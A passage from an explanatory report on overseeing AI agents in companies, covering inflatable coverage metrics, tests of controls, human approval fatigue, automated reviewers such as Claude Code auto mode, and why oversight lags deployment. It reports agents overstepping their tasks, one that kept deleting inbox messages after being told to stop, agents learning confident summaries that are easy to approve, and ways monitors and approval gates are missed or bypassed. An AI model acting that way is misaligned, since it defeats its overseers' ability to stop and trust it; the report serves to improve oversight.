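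When a company deletes an agent from the inventory, it should show that the agent's credentials no longer work. It can also keep retired agents in the inventory under a separate status, so that anyone can check whether they still appear in the logs. When it splits or merges entries, it should apply the counting rule to both the old and new entries. A reviewer can check new definitions against the items listed earlier for oversight and escalation, and would then reject the sentence about the support team.

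The last column is useful only if the comparison figures come from different sources. If the company calculates the share of actions from its inventory, removing an agent from the inventory also removes its actions from the total, so that share improves too. The total should come from the action logs and include actions by agents that aren't in the inventory.

Tested coverage is harder to inflate than defined coverage, but it can still be inflated. Schroeder and colleagues give the example of a badly designed phishing test, in which staff receive fake scam emails. An easy test can produce a higher success rate while revealing less about whether staff would recognize a convincing scam. Similarly, a company could raise its number of tested agents from 36 to 45 by planting errors that no reviewer could miss.

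*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends that people who oversee an agent should not benefit when its output is approved. By the same reasoning, a manager whose bonus depends on coverage shouldn't decide which agents count toward it or choose the tests.

A better target for the example company would be to cut the number of irreversible actions by agents without both controls from 5,600 to zero. Deleting entries or splitting agents wouldn't help meet this target, because the actions would still be in the logs. Staff could still relabel an action as reversible, so any change to these labels should require consent from someone outside the department that runs the agent.

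## Testing whether the controls work

There are five useful ways to test whether a control works, and each has blind spots. For the retailer's refund agent, they might look like this:

| Test | What testers do | What a pass shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration check | Read the live settings, then try a 250-dollar refund without consent | The limit is in force today | Ways around the limit that nobody tried |
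| Replay | Run last quarter's claims through the current rules again | Known cases still get the right result | New kinds of fraud, and how people review claims |
| Planted requests | Put false claims among the approver's real ones | The approver catches claims of this kind | Subtler claims |
| Escalation drill | Trigger a fraud alert at 2am without warning the person on call | Someone with authority answers in time | Whether that person would decide well in a confusing case |
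| Stop and restore | Suspend the agent in the middle of a job and undo its last hour of work | Staff can halt the agent and repair its changes | Effects outside the company, such as emails |

### Running the five tests

A configuration check should look at the running system as well as the settings file, because one setting can override another. For instance, a company can use hooks to run its own checks in Claude Code. Hooks are small programs that start at set points in the agent's work. But the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) describes a setting that turns all hooks off.

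Users also switch controls off. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 25 percent of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and files. Automatic approval by the user contributed to the problem in 80 of them.

Suppliers can change a control too. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made an automated reviewer the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans. A company that checked in July and found approval prompts switched on might not have had them in September, unless it had locked the setting.

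Replay takes little work because the cases already exist. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, used replay to test its automated reviewer. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, describes how the company reduced about 12 hours of employees' sessions to 6,122 labeled actions. Cursor ran some cases repeatedly, because a reviewer that allows the same action six times and blocks it four times probably has an unclear rule. When Cursor changed its policy, it also had to update the labels to match.

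Logs contain few disasters, so Cursor added invented cases, such as an agent reading passwords. Replaying old logs also can't show what an agent would have done after a block. If the payment system rejects a refund, the agent might try store credit instead, but a log in which the refund went through can't contain that attempt.

Planted requests test people as well as software. The approver shouldn't be able to tell which claims are planted, and the payment system should intercept those claims so that no money leaves. How testers plant a request can determine the result. *Ajar* (2026) tested Claude Code's automated reviewer by adding requests for risky actions to the agent's standing instructions. When the same requests were in the user's message, the reviewer allowed every action. A test of whether a reviewer stops an agent from exceeding its task therefore shouldn't make the action look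 like something the user requested.

In an escalation drill, testers record when the alert went out, when someone acknowledged it, when that person decided, and when the agent stopped. In the earlier fraud ring example, each minute of delay costs $3,980. The drill should include the address for reports from outsiders, since the warning about the Medicare portal waited 36 hours in such an inbox. One manager should know about the drill and be able to end it before staff block real customers' refunds.

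Testers should stop the agent in a way that doesn't depend on its cooperation. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. At the retailer, testers should suspend the agent's credentials, then check whether any sub-agents, scheduled jobs or queued payments are still active.

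Undoing an agent's changes is often harder than stopping the agent. If a customer corrects an address after the agent has edited the order, restoring last night's backup also erases the correction. Testers should compare the restored records with a copy from before the test and list every difference. Zhu and Cai caution that having a takeover button doesn't prove that control is effective, and that much of the evidence on recovery comes from environments that testers can reset. The retailer should therefore run at least part of the test on its live system, using changes it knows it can reverse.

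### How many trials are enough

Passing a few trials proves less than it seems to. If a control fails in a share *p* of cases, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual upper limit for *p* is the value that makes this chance 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

When *p* is small, (1 − *p*)ⁿ is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ. Since e⁻³ is about 0.05, the limit is roughly *p* = 3 ÷ *n*. This is the rule of three, the formula used earlier for the refund agent's own errors.

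| Trials without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

The first row uses the exact formula because the rule is inaccurate for very small numbers. After a year of successful quarterly escalation drills, a company still can't rule out that half of its real escalations would fail. The drills are still worthwhile, because a single failure shows the company what to fix.

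One failure in 300 trials raises the upper limit from 1 percent to about 1.6 percent. Testers shouldn't fix the fault and drop that trial from the count. They need to start a new count after repairing a control, just as they do after the agent changes.

The trials also have to be independent and varied. A payment system with a fixed limit will treat 300 identical refunds of 250 dollars the same way, so the last 299 add almost nothing. Thirty different attempts, including split refunds, store credit and a foreign currency, would reveal more. Repetition is useful for a language model because its verdict can change between runs, but it takes many runs. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) notes that 20 repeats could show only that a model changed its verdict less than about 16 percent of the time, which is close to the 15 percent given by the rule of three.

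A clean result may also have nothing to do with the control. In one part of *Scoring Recovery-Time Agent Security* (2026), a Claude agent completed 288 episodes without proposing an unauthorized action, even when the protection under test was absent. By the rule of three, the agent would propose one in no more than about 1 percent of similar episodes. But the protection had nothing to block, so the paper draws no conclusion about how well it works. Testers can avoid this problem by first confirming that the planted action succeeds without the control.

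The number of real cases a human reviewer sees limits how many false ones testers can plant. Ana Ruiz, the retailer's approver, sees 60 large refunds a month. If testers add three false claims a month, they have 36 trials after a year, enough to show a miss rate below about 8 percent if she catches them all. At that rate, reaching 300 trials would take more than eight years. Larger companies can combine results from many approvers, but a good average may hide one who approves everything.

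### How often people miss a bad request

Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work with Claude Code and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, rejected it. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was measuring.

The testers worked in an unfamiliar environment where they had little to lose, and developers may be more careful with their own projects. Anthropic also sells the automated reviewer that did better in the same study. Even so, given these results, a company can't assume that an approval prompt will stop an obviously dangerous command.

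More informative prompts seem to help. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) showed 80 volunteers requests that were sometimes harmful only because of earlier steps. In one example, a user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals, but the agent copies raw invoices into a file and then asks to send it. The tool, recipient and file name in that request all look fine.

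Volunteers approved 55 percent of the unsafe requests when shown a plain prompt, 32.5 percent when shown a full log of earlier steps, and 24.2 percent when shown a screen that stated the combined effect of those steps. The difference between the log and the screen could be due to chance, but both worked much better than the plain prompt.

Volunteers took longer to decide with the better information on the new screen, a median of 33 seconds compared with 16 for the plain prompt. For the company with 2,000 escalated cases a day, 17 extra seconds per case would add more than nine hours of work a day. Volunteers also rejected 14 percent of legitimate requests with the new screen, compared with 8 percent with the plain prompt.

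In Yan's study, people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. The 34 participants who decided on every action blocked about 60 percent of those seven. That figure partly reflects personal preference, because 30 of the 34 allowed the assistant to call the airport and confirm a flight, which many travelers would welcome. They blocked 68 percent of the other six actions.

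| Study | How common the bad requests were | Share that reviewers stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One per session | 13.6% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 7 of 18 | 60% |
| Hossain and colleagues, plain prompt | 6 of 12 | 45% |
| Hossain and colleagues, best screen | 6 of 12 | 76% |

The tasks and participants differed, so the table can't show that bad requests are harder to catch when they are rare. It does suggest caution about tests in which half the requests are bad, since participants soon learn to expect them. An organization should plant bad requests at a realistic rate, even though collecting enough trials then takes longer.

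An approval rate cannot replace this test. Anthropic reports that users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts and infers that many do so by reflex. But if 97 percent of the requests were harmless, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97 percent. Users rejected 39 percent of Claude's plans, which suggests that they engage more with plans than with single commands, though many of those rejections may have been about design rather than safety.

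### Fatigue, shortcuts and lost skill

Anthropic's testers rejected about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is a plausible explanation, though it may not account for the whole difference, because the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked through fastest.

*Oversight Has a Capacity*, published in June 2026, models the effects of such a decline. Its author labeled 125 actions by coding agents, 83 of which needed approval or should have been blocked. Fixed rules and a language model gave each action a risk score, and a simulated reviewer received every action above a chosen score. The reviewer made no mistakes until the number of cases exceeded its capacity. Each further case then lowered its reliability by 2 percentage points, down to a minimum of 20 percent. With a capacity of 25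 cases, the reviewer reached this minimum after 65 cases.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Missed if the agent escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cases | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 cases | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 cases | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating fewer actions let some dangerous ones through without review, but it kept the reviewer alert for the rest. The paper also simulates an attacker who hides one malicious action among harmless ones. When the system escalated 88 percent of the harmless actions, sending 50 of them was enough for the attack to succeed 40 percent of the time. When it escalated 26 percent, the attack failed until the attacker had sent about 100.

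The risk scores were real, but the reviewer and the rate of fatigue were assumed, and the author acknowledges that the result follows directly from those assumptions. Anthropic's testers rejected only 17 percent of dangerous commands even when fresh, so it is unrealistic to assume that a reviewer starts out perfect. The actions were also unusually hard to judge. Three simulated reviewers with different attitudes to risk agreed only moderately on how to label them. It is still plausible that unnecessary escalations make people worse at handling the necessary ones.

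Fewer prompts don't guarantee better decisions, though. Some of Yan's participants set rules in advance for kinds of action such as spending money, and then saw 11 prompts on average instead of 18. They blocked only about 40 percent of the actions outside the task. Most of their rules required the assistant to ask, and when it asked about an action outside the task, they approved it two-thirds of the time. Having set the rules may have made them feel protected, and so more willing to approve. Fatigue probably mattered little, because a session had only 18 actions.

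*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, also from June 2026, shows how experienced people save effort. Its researchers interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. Participants rarely watched agents in real time, partly because they gave them small tasks that finished quickly. When they reviewed finished work, they used four shortcuts, each of which suggests a defect to plant:

- They treated the agent's plan as a record of what it had done. Testers can plant a change that isn't in the plan.
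- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Testers can plant a fault that the tests don't cover.
- They skimmed summaries and lists of changes. Testers can plant an error that the summary leaves out.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know. Testers can plant a mistake in an unfamiliar programming library and see whether the reviewer asks a specialist.

One developer trusted a result more when two agents agreed, which is risky if both tend to make the same mistakes. Another insisted on reading and approving every line. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, the researchers' company, so the study can't show how common each habit is. People who assign longer tasks may also behave differently. But these were experienced developers at well-resourced firms, and less experienced reviewers would probably not do better.

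*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper from August 2026, argues that human oversight gets worse over time. Overseers need skill, attention and knowledge of the work, and people lose all three when an agent does the work for them. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983. The better a system works, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are for the rare cases when they have to step in. The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, tired users may teach the agents to produce confident summaries that are easy to approve.

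Much of the paper's evidence is indirect and comes from studies of people who wrote essays with AI, doctors who ignored repeated alerts and developers who described their own boredom. None of these studies measured how well someone oversees an agent after a year in the job, and the feedback loop is a hypothesis. The authors reject the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that search engines return results for a person to judge, while agents act. They partly accept that better tools would help, but argue that no interface can make up for long shifts or missing expertise. Hossain and colleagues' results fit that view, since the best screen more than halved unsafe approvals but still let a quarter through.

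A deployer can watch for this decline between tests. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests tracking whether reviewers still take longer over complex cases and ask for more information when the stakes rise. If someone misses a planted error, the company can give them a break, a different task or retraining. The paper warns that collecting this data amounts to workplace surveillance and that managers may use it to judge performance. Reviewers who fear being judged could start rejecting anything unusual, which would improve their scores but delay honest customers' refunds.

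### Automated reviewers

Some developers of coding agents now replace most approval prompts with a second AI model. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced one such reviewer as a preview in March. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how it works:

1. Fixed rules allow actions that Anthropic considers low-risk, such as reading files and editing files inside the project.
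2. A model checks the other actions and makes a quick decision to allow or block. It sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into agreeing.
3. If the quick check flags an action, the model reasons about it at greater length.
4. If the model still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the agent stops and a person takes over. If the agent is running without a user interface, the process ends.

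Anthropic tested the reviewer on three sets of actions:

| Error | Actions tested | Quick check alone | Quick check and longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms on employees' ordinary actions | 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses on real actions that went beyond the user's request | 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses on invented attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The longer reasoning removes most false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17 percent miss rate is about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could be roughly 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For instance, it could treat a request to "clean up" some code as permission to overwrite shared history.

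In Anthropic's August study, the reviewer blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands shown to the paid testers. The testers caught six of the 116 it missed. Showing every command to both would have raised the share caught from 89.0 to 89.6 percent, so a second check adds little if people look at the commands as briefly as the testers did.

The August article also reports on prompt injection. Trajectory Labs, an outside firm that Anthropic commissioned, ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09 percent of attempts succeeded even without added safeguards, so the test provides almost no evidence of how well the reviewer works. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the attack success rate fell from 19 percent with full access to 5.8 percent with OpenAI's reviewer. This is better evidence that an automated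 reviewer can help, although OpenAI has since released a new version.

Auto mode also appears to do better in real use. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work.

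A test of an automated reviewer should include harmful file edits as well as harmful commands, because the reviewer can't catch actions that are never sent to it. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) stress-tested Claude Code's auto mode. According to besthub.dev's summary, *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, 93 of 253 actions that changed something (37 percent) never reached the reviewing model because they counted as ordinary file edits. If a third of an agent's harmful actions skipped the reviewer and it caught 83 percent of the rest, it would stop only 55 percent overall.

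Unlike Anthropic's reviewer, Cursor's Auto-review can open files in the project before deciding, which helps when a short command runs a script whose contents matter. Gomes and McPeak report that it blocks about 4 percent of the actions it reviews and that about 7 percent of chats have at least one interruption. These figures do not measure how often it is wrong. A reviewer could block 4 percent of actions and miss every dangerous one, so the figures cannot be used to rank Cursor's reviewer against Anthropic's.

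### Whether an automated reviewer counts as human oversight

An automated reviewer shouldn't count as human oversight, however few mistakes it makes, because software makes the decision. The same is true of the automated checkpoints for financial agents described earlier. An automated reviewer can still be a good control. A company that replaces careless human approvals with auto mode may become safer even though its share of agents under human approval falls to zero.

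If oversight is meant to prevent harm, this arguably penalizes the better control, because it gives credit for a person who catches 14 percent of dangerous commands but not for software that catches 89 percent. But people also do things that a catch rate doesn't measure. A manager can take responsibility for a decision, explain it to a customer and recognize that the task itself was a mistake. Software errors may also spread more widely, because a flaw in one widely used review program could let the same attack through at thousands of companies on the same day.

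A company should report automated review and human oversight separately, with test results for each. Suppose it moves 40 coding agents from manual approval to auto mode. Developers watch 25 of them, and the other 15 run overnight with nobody on call. The company should report automated review for 40 agents, human supervision for 25 and human approval for none. The handover to a human after repeated blocks doesn't count as supervision for the 15 overnight agents, because nobody is there to take over.

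Some actions should still wait for a person's approval. Anthropic says that auto mode does not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. For those actions, the approver needs more than the plain prompt that most of the paid testers clicked through. The company should also plant bad requests to test whether its own approver does better than the testers did.

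## Why coverage falls behind deployment, and what closes the gap

Nobody appears to have measured the share of agents under control twice with the same method, so the evidence that coverage is falling behind deployment is indirect, though fairly good. Two annual surveys found that a smaller share of organizations had AI policies in 2026 than in 2025, while agents spread. One software company's records show that human review fell behind as AI tools increased the company's output.

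### What repeated surveys show

A single survey can show that controls cover only some of a company's agents, but not whether coverage is falling behind deployment. If controls cover 40 percent of the agents today, that share could have risen from 20 percent or fallen from 60.

Deployment has grown quickly among large companies. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) reports that the share of organizations scaling agents rose from 27 to 40 percent in a year among those with revenue of at least 1 billion dollars, and stayed at about 22 percent among smaller ones. The rise was even faster in KPMG's quarterly survey of about 130 leaders of large US organizations. *From ‘fear factor’ to ‘cognitive fatigue’* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports that the share with agents deployed rose from 11 to 42 percent in six months. KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey* (2026) shows it then leveled off, at 55 and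 53 percent in two consecutive quarters. KPMG later reported 62 percent, but for a broader group that was building, testing or deploying agents. All these figures are shares of companies, not of agents.

The best-known evidence that controls are lagging comes from Darktrace, a cybersecurity vendor. In Darktrace's *New Report* (2025), 45 percent of more than 1,500 security professionals said their organization had a formal policy for the safe use of AI. A year later, Darktrace's *State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) put the share at 37 percent. The share with no plans for a policy rose from 3 to 8 percent, according to Kiteworks' *State of AI Cybersecurity in 2026* (2026), a blog post by another security vendor. (The 2025 release also contains a figure of 37 percent, but for organizations that regularly monitor or audit their use of AI.)

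Two random samples of this size would rarely differ by eight points by chance. But Darktrace surveyed people online, and a different mix of respondents, such as fewer leaders, could explain part of the fall. In a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organization, half of leaders but only 36 percent of practitioners said their organization had a formal AI risk program, according to FM magazine's *As AI use in cybersecurity rises, so do the risks*. If the gap were the same in Darktrace's surveys, seniority could explain the whole fall only if more than half of the sample had changed from leaders to practitioners. That is unlikely, since most of the 2026 respondents held leadership roles.

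IBM's annual study of organizations that have had a data breach points the same way. ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026) compares the last two editions:

| What breached organizations reported | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI governance policy in place | 37% | 32% |
| Policy in development | 22% | 33% |
| No policy | 41% | 35% |
| Strict approval process for AI deployments | 45% | 38% |
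| Regular audits for unapproved AI | 34% | 29% |
| Adversarial testing | 22% | 25% |
| Security incidents involving unapproved AI | 20% | 43% |

More organizations were still writing a policy, so fewer had a finished one and fewer had none. The researchers choose about 600 organizations each year without random sampling, and the companies differ from year to year, so the decline in finished policies does not necessarily mean that any company dropped a control. IBM sells security products that address these gaps.

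McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026), a repeated survey of about 500 organizations, found that the average score for responsible AI practices rose from 2.0 to 2.3 on a four-level scale. The two averages may not be fully comparable because McKinsey added agent controls to the scoring model in 2026. Only about 30 percent of organizations reached the third level in agent controls.

Written AI policies probably did not spread as fast as agents did. It is less certain that the share of agents under control fell, because a company can have a policy that never mentions agents, or strict controls on its agents and no general AI policy. VentureBeat's monthly polls measure control more directly, since they cover human review of agents' changes, but the results both rose and fell within three months.

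### How human review fell behind at one company

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can review before it is merged into the program.

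The company roughly reached the goal after ten months. The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times. The share with any human review fell from 89 to 68 percent. For every 100 pull requests at the start, the numbers work out roughly like this:

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
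| With human review | 89 | 211 |
| With a reviewer's written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Without human review | 11 | 99 |

Reviewers handled more than twice as many changes as before, yet the number of changes that no colleague reviewed grew ninefold. A manager who saw only the count of completed reviews would have thought oversight was improving. Much of the extra reviewing was also superficial, since the typical reviewer wrote comments on about three changes a month throughout but approved twice as many without comment.

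Automated review filled much of the gap, with the share of pull requests reviewed by an AI tool rising from about 19 to 84 percent. Over nine months, the company's monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer. A company can buy more AI output almost at once, but hiring and training people who can judge it takes much longer.

The loss of human review had no obvious effect on quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and AI-written changes weren't followed by an unusual number of bug fixes. He and colleagues see this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but their measures could miss security flaws, outages and code that is hard to maintain.

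The company differs from most deployers of agents. It encouraged AI use and put no limit on spending, so output probably grew faster than it would elsewhere. A developer also submitted most of the AI-written changes and may have checked them, so "without human review" means only that no second person checked them. When an agent issues refunds, no person submits each one and has that chance to check it.

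*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes the same pressure at other organizations, where reviewers cannot keep up with the volume of code. Some have stopped trying, including the software company StrongDM, which tells its coding agents that humans must not review the code.

### A model of growth and capacity

A simple model shows how quickly a small shortfall adds up. It is an illustration and doesn't estimate what happens at real companies. Suppose a company has 100 agents, all with the controls it requires. The number of agents grows by 10 percent a month, and staff can bring eight more under control each month. After *t* months:

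coverage = (100 + 8*t*) ÷ (100 × 1.1ᵗ)

| Months | Agents | With controls | Coverage | Time to clear the backlog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100% | None |
| 6 | 177 | 148 | 84% | 4 months |
| 12 | 314 | 196 | 62% | 15 months |
| 24 | 985 | 292 | 30% | 7 years |

The last column assumes that no more agents arrive. In the first month, the company adds ten agents and controls eight, so coverage is still 98 percent and nobody is likely to worry. Staff never slow down, and the number of controlled agents nearly triples in two years, but coverage falls to 30 percent.

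Growth of 10 percent a month roughly triples the number of agents in a year, which is much slower than the fifteenfold increase in active agents that Microsoft reported for its own products. Growth would eventually slow at any company, and staff would probably get faster with practice, so the model is more useful for comparing remedies than for predicting coverage.

Doubling the staff delays the fall in coverage but doesn't prevent it. If staff can handle 16 agents a month instead of eight, coverage is 87 percent after one year and 47 percent after two. With the original team, coverage falls to 47 percent after 17 months, about seven months sooner. To keep up for the full two years, staff would have to handle 90 new agents in the last month alone.

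### Reducing the work for each agent

Since hiring can't keep pace with that kind of growth, the company has to spend less time on each agent. One way is to build the controls into a template for new agents. The consultancy BCG recommends such templates, or "golden paths". The template gives an agent its own identity, enters it in the registry and sends its activity to the monitoring system. The developer adds only the part specific to the task. BCG claims this cuts setup from weeks to a day, or about tenfold.

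If the staff who set up controls also became ten times as fast, the company in the model could keep up for 22 months. That is optimistic, because BCG's figure describes building an agent, not setting up its controls. A template can automatically limit an agent's access to a payment system, but someone still has to decide who will approve refunds and whether that person has time.

Templates also take a long time to introduce. BCG describes a drug company that had hundreds of agents and planned a 12-month program. The teams that ran the most important platforms resisted central control at first. BCG sells this kind of work and doesn't report how much coverage improved. A fault in a template would spread to every agent built from it, so the company should test templates more thoroughly than individual agents.

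Organizations can also save time by requiring fewer controls for agents that can do little harm. Bradesco, a Brazilian bank, sorts AI projects with a short series of questions, such as whether the project involves personal data and whether a person must stay in the loop. The answers together determine the project's risk level and set of controls, as Markovic (2026) reports in *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance*.

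If 80 percent of new agents in the model are low-risk and need only a tenth of the usual staff time, the average agent takes 28 percent of the usual time (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.1). Capacity then rises from 8 to about 29 agents a month. The company keeps up for the whole first year, and coverage after two years is 67 percent instead of 30 percent.

However, some agents end up in the wrong group. The department that wants an agent usually answers the questions, and it benefits from a low rating. An agent that drafts replies to suppliers may be harmless until someone lets it send them. The company can check the ratings by comparing them with each agent's actual permissions, which takes less time than a full review. It should also report the two groups separately, as with the risk zones described earlier.

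### Agents that arrive without an owner

Many agents never go through the process for setting up controls. Employees build some of them, and suppliers add others to software the company already uses. Darktrace notes that nearly every online business application now has AI features. The company may never have decided to deploy such an agent, so nobody there feels responsible for overseeing it.

Ownership seems to matter. In the McKinsey trust survey, organizations with clear responsibility for responsible AI had an average maturity score of 2.6, compared with 1.8 for those without. This correlation doesn't show that ownership raises maturity, because an organization that takes AI risks seriously is more likely both to appoint someone and to adopt the other practices in the survey. But other controls are harder to set up for an agent without an owner, because no one is there to answer questions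 about it.

The most direct remedy is to refuse credentials to any agent that isn't registered with a named owner and the required controls. BCG recommends enforcing this when an agent tries to act, so that company systems reject calls from unregistered agents. An unregistered agent can still exist on someone's laptop, but it can't change an order or pay a refund.

In the model, this rule would keep coverage at 100 percent if everyone followed it. After two years, 292 agents would be running and 693 would be waiting. But some employees wouldn't wait. If they used their own logins to run a tenth of the waiting agents, the company would have 69 uncontrolled agents and coverage of 81 percent. The inventory wouldn't list those agents, so the company might still report 100 percent.

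The harm this rule does depends on how long people have to wait. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, interviewed 154 executives at 128 organizations and found that some still use reviews designed for six-month IT projects. If a two-week experiment has to wait a month for approval, teams may stop asking, which AWS calls "pushing it underground". The interviews don't show how often this happens, and AWS sells tools for building agents, so it has an interest in quick approval.

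Refusing credentials therefore works best along with lighter controls for low-risk agents. Together, the two remedies leave 657 agents under control in the model after two years and 328 waiting. If a tenth of those ran anyway, coverage would be 95 percent:

657 ÷ (657 + 33) ≈ 95%

The company would also have more than twice as many agents in use as under the credential rule alone. It could register each agent on the day someone requests it and give it access to test data until the full controls are in place.

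The rule can't stop agents that already have access. A supplier's software may have permission to edit customer records, and a new agent inside it can use that permission without new credentials. For these products, an administrator should keep new AI features off by default and turn each one on only after someone agrees to own it. Staff may then have to wait for useful features the organization has already paid for.

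### Approvals that outlast what was approved

An organization often approves an agent only once, but the agent keeps changing. BCG warns that one team may take over an agent built by another, along with permissions that nobody has reviewed for the new purpose. For example, if the retailer's finance team copied the refund agent to handle supplier credits, the copy might keep the original's access to customers' addresses.

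The model behind an agent can change even faster. During the study by He and colleagues, Anthropic released three major models, in September 2025, November 2025 and February 2026. The company also replaced one coding tool with another. If a security team had approved a coding agent for one year in August 2025, both the model and the tool could have changed well before the approval expired.

Approvals should expire after a fixed period, and sooner if the model, tools or permissions change. If nobody renews an approval, the agent's credentials stop working. This also removes agents that people have forgotten, which is the easiest way to raise coverage.

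But renewals take staff time. Suppose approvals in the model last 12 months and a renewal takes as long as a first approval. Staff can complete 96 approvals a year, so after the first year the company never has more than 96 agents with a valid approval. Coverage is 31 percent after one year and 10 percent after two. If a renewal takes a quarter as long as a first approval, coverage is 54 and 23 percent, still below the 62 and 30 percent in the original example.

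In the original example, a two-year-old approval counts as valid even if the agent has since gained access to the payment system. The figures are lower when approvals expire because some of the coverage counted before was out of date, not because the agents have become less safe.

A company can limit the extra work by comparing an agent's current settings with the approved ones and asking a person to review only the differences. It could require approvals to be renewed every three months for agents that move money and every year for agents that summarize meetings. If every approval expired on the same date, the owners would face a long list and might renew everything without looking, much as tired reviewers approve prompts.

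### Oversight that uses up the savings

Companies often deploy agents to save labor, but overseeing them takes labor too. Suppose the retailer's staff used to spend six minutes on each of the 1,000 monthly refunds, or 100 hours a month. If someone now checks every refund for three minutes, the agent saves only 50 hours. If someone checks only the 60 refunds over 200 dollars, the checks take three hours and the agent saves 97.

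| Refunds that a person checks | Hours of checking | Hours saved |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 50 | 50 |
| The 60 above 200 dollars | 3 | 97 |
| None | 0 | 100 |

A manager who wants to save labor has a reason to check as little as possible. In this case, the company can avoid most of the conflict between saving labor and checking the agent's work by choosing the largest refunds, which the three hours are enough to cover. The conflict is harder to avoid when every case matters, as with job applications.

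Many organizations seem to have settled on partial checking. In a KPMG (2026) survey, 52 percent of leaders said their main way to reduce the risks of agents over the next 6 to 12 months would be to have a person validate the outputs without overseeing each action. Checking only outputs takes less time but can miss harmful steps along the way, such as an agent copying customer data to the wrong place before producing a correct report.

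In *The State Of Agentic AI In 2026* (2026), the analyst firm Forrester argues that companies have to log every autonomous action and be able to defend it to an auditor, and that this is still too expensive even for companies that are far ahead with agents. The article doesn't give an amount.

To close the gap, organizations should count the hours of oversight when deciding whether to deploy an agent. The department that gains from the agent should also provide its reviewers. Otherwise, a security team has to do the reviewing while another department gets the savings. He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for how much people review, and how thoroughly, alongside targets for output. They also advise companies to decide in advance which changes can go ahead without human review, and to track which code people no longer read.

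These measures would make some agents look like a poor investment. If careful review takes five minutes and doing the job takes six, an agent whose every case needs review saves only a minute per case. The company could narrow the agent's task or leave the work to people. Training reviewers adds to the cost. In the McKinsey trust survey, nearly 60 percent of respondents named gaps in knowledge and training as the main barrier to responsible AI practices, up from about 50 percent the year before.

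### Products that lack the controls

A company may have the staff and the will to oversee an agent but find that the product doesn't allow it. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined public information on 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025 and found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of them. Four others could act autonomously but had no documented way to stop them: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n.

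On some business platforms, the only options were to stop all agents or withdraw the deployment. If a retailer ran its refund, delivery and stock agents on such a platform, stopping a faulty refund agent would also halt deliveries. Staff might hesitate to use such a disruptive control, even with permission.

The index found gaps in other controls too:

- **Monitoring.** Twelve of the 30 agents had no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reached a usage limit. For many business agents, it was unclear whether a customer could follow a single run.
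- **Intervention.** With five agents, users could not easily step in between giving the task and getting the result.
- **Built-in limits.** Nine agents had no documented safeguards against harmful actions. Platforms for building agents generally offered optional safeguards and left customers to set them up.

Coverage can lag behind deployment even when a product has good controls, partly because some safeguards are optional. In HubSpot Breeze, actions require approval by default, but an agent that starts automatically when data changes can work in the background without approval. Each customer has to notice this and decide whether it is acceptable.

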